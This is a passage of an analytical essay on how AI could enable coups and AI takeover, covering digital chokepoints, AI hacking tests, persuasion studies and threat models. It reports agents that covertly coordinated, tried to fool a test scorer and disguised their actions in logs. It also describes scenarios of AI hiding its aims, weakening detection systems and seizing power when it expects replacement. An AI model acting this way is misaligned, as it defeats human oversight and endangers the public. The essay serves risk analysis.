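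More data could reduce both kinds of error, but Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that it would solve the problem. People change their behavior when they know a system is watching them, and local officials manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. Plotters would have more reason than most to do the same.

Researchers disagree about how much AI would limit people's ability to refuse orders. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, warns that autocrats will use AI to root out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate, unless democracies act to prevent it. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that a regime still needs people to enforce its orders, who can shirk, defect or disobey.

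Both may be right, depending on how many people refuse. A ruler who can identify three reluctant officials in a ministry can dismiss them and frighten the rest. If half the ministry is reluctant, he still has to find others to do their work, and the police he sends to arrest them may be reluctant too. Monitoring could therefore stop resistance from starting, because the first few people to refuse would be alone and easy to find. It would do much less against a refusal as widespread as the one in Seoul.

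### Replacing subordinates

Replacing people with AI would help a plotter even if many of them refused to cooperate. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Two and a half years later, Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, told an interviewer that a growing number of its presenters did not exist and were generated by AI. Such presenters can't protest on air, and they couldn't refuse to read out a plotter's statement.

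Some governments have announced much larger plans. In 2025, Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. The following year, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. The American government listed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026, 70 percent more than in the last year of the Biden administration, according to *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). The number of uses is a poor measure of how many people a government could do without, because one use might be a tool that summarises letters and another might decide who receives a benefit.

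Gunitsky and Schneier think that rulers who replace people with AI will still depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these engineers the new digital praetorians, after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose their successors. A ruler can't easily judge the engineers' work, so if they delayed an alert by a few hours during an uprising, or made a camera network fail, he might never learn that they had done it on purpose.

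Russia already treats computer specialists as hard to replace. When they began to leave the country after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages. Gunitsky explains that a regime can't know in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep many more than it uses.

Automation may reduce the number of people who can refuse to go along with a coup from many thousands to perhaps a few dozen. That helps the ruler in some ways, since he can pay a few dozen people very well and watch them closely. But a small group can conspire more easily than an army. If three engineers could switch off a capital's automated defences, a plotter would need to win over only those three.

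Engineers would have less power if AI systems learned to maintain one another. Gunitsky expects people to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous. A ruler who no longer needed engineers would also have nobody to check his systems for secret loyalties, unless he trusted other AI systems to do it.

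Most autocracies can't build the most capable AI systems themselves, so they will have to depend on foreigners. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the large data centre that the Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. Rulers have long used foreign guards to protect themselves against coups, because outsiders have fewer ties to local rivals. Byzantine emperors had the Varangians, and Abu Dhabi's crown prince hired a battalion of foreigners in 2011. But a foreign government can take an AI system away. In June 2026, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut both models off for everyone until the end of the month. A ruler whose police and ministries ran on those models would have had to do without them for more than two weeks.

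## Which digital systems could become chokepoints

A digital system is a chokepoint to the extent that many institutions depend on it, they can't quickly do without it, and nobody can lawfully regain control of it in time. A ruler whose ministries run on one company's AI models depends on that company much as General Kornilov depended on the railway workers in 1917.

How quickly people must be able to replace a system to keep it from becoming a chokepoint depends on how long a seizure of power takes. Luttwak allows plotters 12 to 24 hours to take over a government. If ministries can switch to another system within an hour, plotters gain very little by seizing the old one, but a system that takes a week to replace could affect the whole coup. To keep power for years, plotters would need to control something that people can't replace for years.

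How a system can be lawfully recovered depends on who has seized it. If outsiders break in, the owner can shut them out and call the police. If the plotter is the owner, such as a company's chief executive, a court or a minister has to overrule him, and somebody has to enforce the decision.

Plotters may also be able to stop a system but not use it, just as the railway workers could keep Kornilov's soldiers away from Petrograd but couldn't give them orders.

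The table applies the test to four kinds of system as of December 2026. The times are rough estimates.

| System | Who depends on it | Time to do without it | Who can lawfully take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models and computing | A growing number of institutions, often with several suppliers | Days for simple tasks, months for critical ones | The government of the country where the supplier operates |
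| One institution's network | Mainly that institution | Hours to weeks | Its owner |
| Authentication of orders and identities | Nearly every institution | Hours if people can check orders another way, months or years to replace the technology | Whoever issues the keys, unless the mathematics is at fault |
| Public communication | Nearly everyone | Minutes, while other channels work | The owner, a regulator or a court |

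### The supply of frontier models and computing

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, argues that states may come to rely on one company's AI for protection from that same AI. In *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she compares AI to cars, which the police need because criminals have them. AI can now find weaknesses in software so quickly that developers need AI to fix them in time. Auditors may come to need AI to counter AI-run fraud, and armies may come to need it to defend against other armies' AI.

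This alone would make AI indispensable, but no single company would be, since a state could buy from several. Cotra worries that one company could pull so far ahead that its rivals' systems can't defend anyone against its own. Using Anthropic's model as her example, she says we might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Secret loyalties and exclusive access would then be far more dangerous, because the police and the army would have no other AI able to protect them.

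A company could pull ahead in this way even if its lead in months stayed the same. If some measure of AI capability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its rival has a system about 1.2 times as capable (2 to the power of 3/12). If AI speeds up AI research until capability doubles every month, a three-month lead makes its system eight times as capable. No agreed measure of this kind exists, so the numbers only illustrate why Cotra thinks a small lead could become decisive.

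Cotra notes that the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second, though it succeeded in only two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

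Models that anyone can download and run trail the leading ones by only about four months on individual hacking tasks and seven months on the simulated attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of six to ten months. These models matter for Cotra's argument because no company can switch off a copy that a government already runs on its own computers. But the institute warns that its results don't show whether downloadable models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability.

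Governments have begun to use AI to defend their networks, but they aren't tied to one supplier. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes trials of frontier models in its own cyber defence. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using a range of these models to look for errors in its research platform and fixed several real problems.

It is also unclear how much protection already depends on having the best AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August 2026 warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other services. Some signatories sell AI that defenders would use, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is also concerned. In September, one of its senior officials argued that attackers can use AI more freely than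 defenders, although nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as the number of software fixes, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

By late November the UK's cyber agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI. However, Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and often used cheap downloadable models. Organisations that fix known problems promptly can still protect themselves against such attacks, whichever company is ahead.

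The strongest reason to doubt that the leading companies will stay close in capability is that outsiders can compare only the models they can test. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, where they can speed up the next round of research. A company might also release less to protect its lead. Two companies whose public models look equal could then differ greatly in capability, and a government might not find out until one of them had gained a great deal of power. Partly for this reason, Cotra would make companies sell any model they use themselves.

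A government that can choose another AI supplier may still be unable to switch overnight. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters could change models in a day, but an army would need months to test a new model in its weapons. The new supplier would also need enough spare computing capacity to take on the work.

Governments have a lot of legal power over AI suppliers in their own territory. The American government showed this in June 2026, when its order led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. Foreign customers had no comparable power to restore access. An American company that tried to use its position against Washington would be relying on data centres that police can enter and that need electricity from outside.

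A government's legal power over an AI company is only useful if the people enforcing it can act without the company's AI. If the police, the courts and the army all ran on that AI, the government could order the company to hand over control but would have nobody to enforce the order. The supply of frontier models is not a single chokepoint today, but it could become one if a company gained a large lead after the state had automated enforcement.

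### Networks

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best public evidence that AI can break into a well-protected network on its own. The institute simulated the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research, and did not plant any way in. It asked AI models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems without telling them how. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

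Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest taking about five hours. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. The network was small and had no real users. It had automated protection, but no security team watched it or responded to the attack. A setup error also gave the models better initial access than the institute had intended. But the institute thinks a bigger budget, better tools or a human guide could have improved the results.

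*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security firm Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The institute's easier conditions may explain some of the difference.

AI models have also broken into real networks. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. According to Martin, most of these cases involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords.

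The institute's test had no security team, so it did not measure whether people watching the network would have caught the models. For someone planning a coup, this is probably the test's most important limitation. Whether a break-in takes five hours or forty matters little to a plotter who can prepare for months, but he must avoid being noticed.

An undetected intruder could read an institution's files and stop its computers, but could not command it unless its staff carried out the intruder's orders. A battalion that received a strange order over the army's network could call its usual commanders, as officers in Benin did.

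The institution can also disconnect its network. This would disrupt its own work, which might be enough for plotters who only need a ministry or a headquarters out of action for a day. But they couldn't use a disconnected ministry to govern the country the following week.

Plotters also gain much more by commanding machines than by disabling them. In the earlier example with a 30 percent automated share, commanding the government's machines raised the limit on what plotters could topple from 0.35 to 0.65. If they can only switch the machines off, the limit stays at 0.35, although the government loses the machines' strength.

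A single institution's network is therefore a fairly weak chokepoint, unless the institution is the army or its machines act on orders without human approval. Services that many institutions share are more worrying. The AI Security Institute points out that most organisations rely on cloud companies for security tools and to check who is logging in, so one supplier may control access to hundreds of institutions. The simulated company used no such services, so the test didn't measure whether AI could compromise them.

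### Systems that authenticate orders and identities

An officer who receives an order over a network can't see who sent it. Digital signatures address this problem, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them but anyone can check them. Related cryptographic methods let a computer confirm that the person logging in is the minister. If plotters could forge signatures, their orders would seem to come from the usual superior in the usual form, so the machine-like state that Luttwak describes would carry them out.

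Nearly every institution depends on cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency warning that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" need it for secure communications and trusted systems.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that tests of their unreleased models had turned up weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently of the other. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they are as old as the methods.

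The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US government approved to withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods or explain how to exploit the weaknesses. British officials confirmed the discovery and agreed that there was no immediate threat. Nobody has shown that a plotter could use these weaknesses to forge a government's orders today.

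Still, the discoveries go further than what Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a newer signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the weaknesses found since then are in cryptography that institutions rely on.

Institutions can replace the weak cryptographic methods, but it will take a long time. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies urged organisations to adopt the new standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, had expected to need several years to move their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A government with thousands of old systems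 will probably take longer. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness by how easily an organisation can change its cryptography, because no single method is certain to stay safe.

People can often check an order without this technology, by telephoning a commander they know or sending somebody to ask. A forged order might keep a battalion in its barracks for a few hours, which could be long enough for a coup, but governing this way for a month would be much harder. A machine that carries out any order with a valid signature does not make such checks, so authentication will become a stronger chokepoint as armies and ministries automate.

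If a thief steals a secret key, whoever issued it can cancel it and issue another. Issuing new keys of the same kind doesn't help when the mathematics is weak, because all of them are at risk. But plotters can't stop others from finding the same weakness. Two companies found these weaknesses separately, and they warned that American labs are not the only ones doing research. A plotter relying on such a weakness couldn't be sure that the government had not already found it and changed its systems.

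The companies' separate discoveries also suggest that their unreleased models are close in ability, which counts against Cotra's scenario for now. It is hard to say how close, because the companies have not published exactly when they made each discovery.

They reported the weaknesses to the American government before telling the public. This makes sense against foreign attackers and criminals, but it protects a parliament or court less against a president attempting a self-coup, because the president's agencies would know of the weaknesses first. So far, the government has responded by urging everyone to move to safer methods.

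Lawful authorities could also lose control without any forgery. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) analyses a small hypothetical system by hand and finds that permissions which seem safe when officials review them one by one can together defeat a lawful order to stop an AI system.

### Public communication

AI systems can now change people's opinions better than expert humans can, at least in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared in advance, but the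 AI systems still moved people's views by 4.6 percentage points more.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another experiment, AI also influenced what people did, raising money for charity more than three times as effectively as professional canvassers.

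Persuading people during everyday chatbot use is much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots covertly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. A broader index of attitudes showed a slight effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

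The covert chatbots had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to them had encountered the subject. Every participant then received economic news stories and suggested topics, but 40 percent of those with a covert chatbot still never encountered the subject.

A coup would remove this obstacle, because everyone would be asking about the coup that night. But plotters need officers to share a belief about who is winning, which is different from changing their opinions about a policy. Neither experiment measured such beliefs.

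Private persuasion may do little to create such a shared belief, for the same reason that phoning colonels one at a time works less well than broadcasting on national radio. Even if a chatbot convinces an officer that the government is weak, he will stay in his barracks if he thinks his colleagues haven't heard this.

Covert persuasion could in theory work without a broadcast. An officer who doesn't notice a chatbot's influence may think he has judged the situation well and assume that his colleagues have reached the same view. Suppose that plotters again need to convince everyone that a government with a strength of 0.55 has a strength of only 0.45. If chatbots moved every officer's estimate that far, all the officers would join the coup. But the chatbots in the experiment by Velez and colleagues reached only 60 percent of their targets in eight weeks. If chatbots reached the same share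 of officers and fully convinced them all, the coup would barely get the 55 percent it needed, and the experiment found an effect on people's attitudes far smaller than full persuasion.

A company could also make its chatbot announce openly that the coup had won. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users soon noticed. Velez and colleagues expect such obvious persuasion to provoke a backlash from customers and regulators. The prospect of a backlash might deter a company that wants to influence an election over several months, but it would matter less to plotters who need only a few hours.

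This kind of announcement would work best if nearly every officer used the same chatbot and knew that the others did too. It would then be close to the national broadcast that Singh thinks coup-makers need. Officers can currently compare several chatbots, watch television or call one another, so they could check the claim within minutes.

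## When the AI acts for itself

Most people in a coup expect to go on living under whoever wins. A colonel who stays in his barracks while a junta takes over will probably keep his job, and one who joins early may get a better one. An AI system that seized power for its own ends might have nothing like this to offer them, so it isn't obvious that it could win the way coup-makers do, by convincing people that it is about to win.

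### Why people might refuse to join an AI

Singh's account of coups, in which officers join the side they expect to win, applies only if they can accept either result. If an AI system declared on national radio that it had taken control and meant to get rid of everybody, officers would much rather resist together than surrender together. The broadcast would still create common knowledge, but every officer would know that the others had the same enemy.

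Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI systems could defeat humanity, accepts that they would be in trouble if they showed their intentions too early. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, he points out that people could attack or switch off the few places that house most of the servers.

The threshold for a coup whose winners punish bystanders, (b + c)/(b + c + k), shows how much open hostility would weaken an AI's attempt to seize power. As before, b is an officer's gain from joining a successful coup, c his loss from staying out of one, and k his loss from joining a failed one. An AI that would treat everyone equally badly gives him no reason to help. If it won, he would be just as badly off whether or not he had joined, so b + c is zero and so is the threshold. The AI can then topple only a government that would fall without any human help.

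However, people might help an AI they all feared if it treated its helpers less badly than everyone else. Suppose an officer rates life after an AI victory at −100 if he stayed out and −60 if he helped, and expects to lose 40 if he helps and the AI fails. Then b is −60, c is 100 and k is 40, so the threshold is 40/80, or 0.5. An ordinary coup has the same threshold when its participants have as much to gain as to lose, but here every officer wants the AI to lose.

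But the officers would have to believe the AI's promise. A junta has some reason to treat its supporters well because it will need soldiers and officials after it wins, whereas an AI with enough machines to do their work would lack that reason. People who all want the AI to fail can also say so openly and organise against it, which is harder for officers who secretly favour different sides. An openly hostile AI would therefore probably need far more force of its own than a coup-maker does.

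### How an AI could avoid open hostility

An AI could have a person announce the takeover. Officers would see a general or a president they knew, and they wouldn't have to decide whether to accept rule by an AI. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might gain human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them better once the systems are in charge.

An AI that acts through a human leader can still use the mechanism of a coup, but it faces most of the difficulties of an ordinary one. Apart from any machines the AI could contribute, the leader would need the same rank, units and credibility as any other plotter. The AI would then have to take power from him. If he has a 50 percent chance of winning and the AI then has an 80 percent chance of displacing him, its overall chance is 40 percent. Displacing him may be the easier step if he relied on AI systems to take power.

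An AI could also hide its aims until people depended on it. Ajeya Cotra describes this route in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). In this scenario, AI agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and recruit newer models. The company hands these agents more and more of its work until they control how it develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend so heavily on the company's systems that the agents can seize power by force. The agents don't need to persuade any officers to join, because the officers don't know they have a choice.

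This plan assumes that nobody discovers the agents for a long time. If people had a 5 percent chance of finding them each month, the agents would have a 29 percent chance of staying hidden for two years. Newer models would also have to adopt the same aims, and armies would have to automate much more than they have so far. Steckler, who cites Cotra's account as an example of what he doubts, adds that overcoming the physical obstacles would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the risks of AI. He is right that a slow route gives people more chances to notice, but dependence on AI might not look suspicious, because companies and governments have ordinary reasons to use AI more.

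Even after people discovered an AI, it could offer some of them a deal. Karnofsky mentions one in which a government helps AI systems defend their own territory. The AI systems might then build enough destructive power to make other countries hesitate to attack, as countries hesitate to attack many small states today. Near-universal hostility may not prevent this, because the AI needs only one government to accept. If each of ten governments independently had a 10 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is about 65 percent.

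Each government's decision would depend partly on the others, and a country that seemed about to accept a deal might face threats or an attack. It might also doubt that the AI would keep its promises. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that intelligence alone doesn't make such bargains succeed. Capable parties can still end up in destructive conflict because they can't commit to an agreement, disagree about what is fair, or misjudge each other's strength. Even a successful deal would only give the AI a base, and it would still be far from winning.

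### Many systems of ordinary ability

Karnofsky thinks an AI system could seize power without being much more intelligent than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Drawing on a forecast by Cotra, he supposes that training the first AI system with human-level skills takes 10^30 computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. With as much computing as training took, the developer could run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the American armed forces by more than a hundred to one and equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

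The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. If training took a hundredth as much computing but running each copy took no less, there would be about 3 million copies. But Karnofsky expects AI systems to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so that number might soon grow.

A large force counts for little in a coup if it is in the wrong place, and 300 million remote workers would not control a single barracks. Karnofsky thinks people would solve much of this problem for the AI systems by putting them in charge of companies, robots and perhaps weapons, because doing so would be profitable. A fairly small amount of property safe from shutdown would then let them recruit allies and develop weapons. This is plausible over several years, but the AI systems would need time and secrecy as well as numbers.

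Running only a few AI systems would not necessarily be safer. If anyone could still rent large amounts of computing power, a single system that escaped could use it to make many copies of itself. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman comparing this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark.

### Whether AI systems would act together

Karnofsky assumes that AI systems coordinate against humanity. If they don't, one company's systems could help people stop another's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), gives two reasons why they might work together. They may want the same outcome, or they may make a deal that each expects to gain from. Copies of one model are more likely to want the same outcome, although each copy might want power only for itself. Systems from companies that train their models very differently are less likely to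 turn against people at the same time.

Some AI systems might be easy to recruit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that care mainly about things like earning reward in training or getting deployed. Many of them would be satisfied with so little that other AI systems, or people trying to take power, could easily win them over. Their developers could presumably keep them loyal in the same way, since developers can also easily give them rewards.

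The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that separate AI agents can organise themselves without permission. Cotra helped investigate it with METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company had meant to keep apart, found ways to exchange messages, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how to fool the automated scorer of a hacking test. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get useful information for the group, and some disguised their actions in the logs.

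Cotra had expected a handful of agents acting more or less separately. She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That seems to overstate the danger, because the agents were trying to beat a test and didn't try very hard to hide from people. They also came from one developer and had similar tasks, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. The incident is therefore better evidence that agents from one company can coordinate than that systems from rival companies would.

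The coup mechanism may work better among AI systems than between an AI and people. An AI system would not attempt a takeover alone if it expected to fail, but it might join an attempt if it expected many others to join. Karnofsky compares this to people who don't attack their government alone but wait until they see a chance to win together. If each system had nine times as much to gain as to lose, perhaps because its developer was about to retire it anyway, the threshold formula gives 0.9. The systems would then join even an attempt that needed almost all of them to succeed. A shared message board could serve the same purpose as the radio station in a coup, since every system that used it would know that others were reading the same messages.

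AI systems could also take power from people without agreeing on anything. Carlsmith considers a case in which each system stops following human instructions and acts independently. Spain and England were rivals when they colonised the Americas, but that didn't protect the people who already lived there.

### Takeover compared with trade

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that a violent takeover is likely. He expects many competing AI systems, with power spread unevenly among them, as it is among people, companies and countries, where one party rarely holds more than 80 percent of the total. AI systems may get better at coordinating, but he expects this to happen gradually, so people would have time to notice and respond.

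Barnett also thinks that an AI able to take over might do better by trading. In a comment on Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024), he argued that a takeover can be irrational even when it is possible, or even easy. War destroys things that both sides could have used, and the attacker might lose. If people are weak, the AI can defeat them more easily but also gains less by doing so, because they were never much of a threat.

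Suppose that AI systems own 90 percent of the world's wealth and people own the rest. If a war would destroy 15 percent of all wealth, the AI systems would end up with 85 percent of the original total even if they won and took everything left, which is less than they had before. Barnett's argument works well in this case. But if the AI systems own 5 percent and never expect to own more, winning the same war would make them 17 times richer. They would gain on average even if they had only a 10 percent chance of winning and lost everything otherwise. The argument is therefore much weaker for an AI that has no property or legal rights than for one that is already rich and secure.

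Wealth may not make an AI secure either. If AI systems gained most of the world's capital within a few years but had no political power, governments might tax it away. Even a weak humanity could also create a strong rival by building new AI systems with different goals. And an AI that cared about resources beyond Earth might regard the losses from a war here as trivial.

The most serious problem for Barnett's view is that an AI may expect its advantage to be temporary. If its developers will soon replace it or learn to control it better, it can't wait for trade to make it rich. A promise to share power with it later might not help, because nothing would force people to keep the promise once they were stronger. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a historical parallel, the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War. On this view, Germany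 preferred an early war to a later one it was more likely to lose.

Barnett accepts that this is a real problem and finds the argument for it more persuasive than the usual arguments that AI systems would take over suddenly and violently. He proposes giving AI systems legal rights and making institutions flexible enough for these systems to gain influence peacefully. It is uncertain whether people would do this quickly enough. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thought the risk might be considerably higher in the very long run.

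### The chance of success an AI would need

The attempt condition expresses this disagreement in numbers. If an AI values success at 100 and failure at 0, the percentage chance of success it needs equals the value it places on waiting. An AI that values waiting at 40, perhaps because it expects to do fairly well through trade, needs a 40 percent chance. An AI with the same abilities might value waiting at only 5 because it expects its developer to replace it next month, and it would then need only a 5 percent chance.

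Replacement would matter less to the AI if it expected its successor to have the same goals. The successor might later have a better chance of seizing power, so the older AI would lose little by waiting.

The risk of discovery also reduces the value of waiting. For the agents that had a 29 percent chance of staying hidden for two years, waiting is worth about 23 if they would then have an 80 percent chance of seizing power and would otherwise get nothing. If people had only a 2 percent chance of finding them each month, waiting would be worth about 49. Closer monitoring can therefore make an AI more willing to act early, although it should also make an early attempt less likely to succeed.

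Carlsmith also considers inhibition, which the basic condition leaves out. He imagines an employee who thinks she has an even chance of succeeding if she tries to steal $10 million from her company. She compares the money with her present life and with what would happen if the police caught her. She may also dislike lying and stealing, and Carlsmith calls this dislike inhibition. A simple way to include it is to subtract it from the value of success. The table shows the chance of success an AI would then need, with success still valued at 100 and failure at 0.

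| Value of waiting | No inhibition | Inhibition of 20 | Inhibition of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 5% | 6.25% | 12.5% |

An inhibition of 60 stops the AI that values waiting at 40, because it would need a chance of success above 100 percent. The AI that expects replacement would still try if its chance of success were above 12.5 percent. Training an AI to dislike deception or violence may therefore be much less effective if the AI has almost nothing to lose.

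Carlsmith distinguishes "easy" power-seeking, which is very likely to succeed, from "non-easy" power-seeking, which has a real chance but could well fail. When power-seeking is easy, an AI can almost ignore the consequences of failure. It probably also has many ways to take over, so it can choose one that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions. It then only has to prefer having power to its best alternative. If an AI values success at 100 and failure at 0, and has no inhibition to overcome, it would try at a 99 percent chance of success even if it valued waiting at 95. At a 20 percent chance, it would try only if it valued waiting at less than 20.

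Much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes that an AI would have a decisive strategic advantage, which would make power-seeking easy. Carlsmith thinks this has led people to neglect what an AI would do if success were uncertain. The classic argument also relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a very wide range of goals. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of this idea establishes a version strong enough to support the argument.

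Thorstad's criticism is strongest when seizing power is not easy, because an AI then needs a strong preference for power to justify the risk. When success is nearly certain, a slight preference is enough, but some AI systems might not have even that. For example, a model that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for control of the world. Barnett's objection also still applies when success is certain, because an AI that does well enough by trading may prefer waiting to seizing power.

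### Attempts with no real chance of success

In his 2024 essay, Carlsmith assumed that an AI attempting a takeover would think it had a realistic chance of success, and that its estimate would be reasonably accurate. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, considers what could happen without this assumption. A model might seek power because of the character it took on in training, or because training rewarded similar behaviour, rather than because power would help it achieve anything else.

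Such a model might also have very uneven abilities. Taylor expects models to be good at self-contained tasks whose results are easy to check, such as hacking, but bad at judging whether an action helps a larger plan. A model could then succeed at each dangerous step of a plan that had no chance of working overall.

Either fault would make an AI try too often. An AI that values waiting at 5 will act if it wrongly believes it has a 10 percent chance of success, even if its real chance is zero. If it also values the attempt itself at 10, it will act even when it knows it can't win, so lowering its chance of success would not deter it. Taylor therefore puts more weight on what Carlsmith calls option control, which means limiting what an AI can do instead of relying on what it wants.

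Taylor illustrates this danger with three scenarios, so it is hard to say how likely the danger is. The Hugging Face attack partly supports the concern, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company for the sake of a test. It shows that models can do harm without trying to seize power, but since these agents weren't trying to, it doesn't show that models would misjudge their chances of succeeding.

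If Taylor is right, this danger will arrive before any AI has a realistic chance of taking over, so people who waited for signs of a decisive advantage before taking precautions would be too late. They would also be too late for an AI that expected to be replaced and was willing to attempt a takeover with a 5 percent chance of success.

Small chances of success also add up over many attempts. If 20 AI systems each made an independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64 percent. Real attempts would not be independent, because people would probably tighten their defences after the first failure. But this helps only if they notice the failure and respond before the next attempt.

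Carlsmith suggests an earlier point of danger, which he calls a global vulnerability condition. Humanity reaches this point when people stay in control only because they successfully restrict what AI systems can do, or because systems with a real chance of taking power choose not to try. He thinks people may well avoid building a single AI with a decisive advantage, but only with the help of other powerful AI systems that keep it in check. People would then depend on those systems not to seek power themselves, so he thinks this wider vulnerability will be much harder to avoid.

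## From seizing one government to lasting control of the world

Plotters who win a coup still have to keep power, and the usual success rate for coups measures only whether they hold it for the first week. Anyone who wanted lasting control of the world would have to outlast their opponents at home and overcome every other government.

### How long coup leaders last

Some coup leaders last only months. Husni al-Za'im seized power in Syria in March 1949. Another officer overthrew and killed him in August, and a third overthrew the second in December. Paul-Henri Damiba took power in Burkina Faso in January 2022 and lost it to Captain Ibrahim Traoré eight months later. Other coup leaders last decades. Muammar Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years after his coup in 1969, and Mobutu ruled Zaire for nearly 32 years after his in 1965.

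These cases show the range but not the average. The early years are probably the most dangerous, since in the data Baker and colleagues used, the regimes that fell to coups were younger on average than those that survived. But those data cover all regimes, including those that came to power lawfully.

A junta is especially vulnerable to counter-coups because it inherits the army that brought down its predecessor. Every officer has just seen that a few units can take the capital. The junta also can't easily ask officers to defend a constitution it has broken.

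The holding threshold depends on how long the ruler wants to last. A ruler with a 10 percent chance of losing power each year has about a 35 percent chance of staying in power for ten years. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, he would have about a 37 percent chance of staying in power for a century. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. No government has come close to that security, so a singleton that lasted as long as Bostrom imagined would need something that past rulers lacked.

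### What a ruler needs from other people

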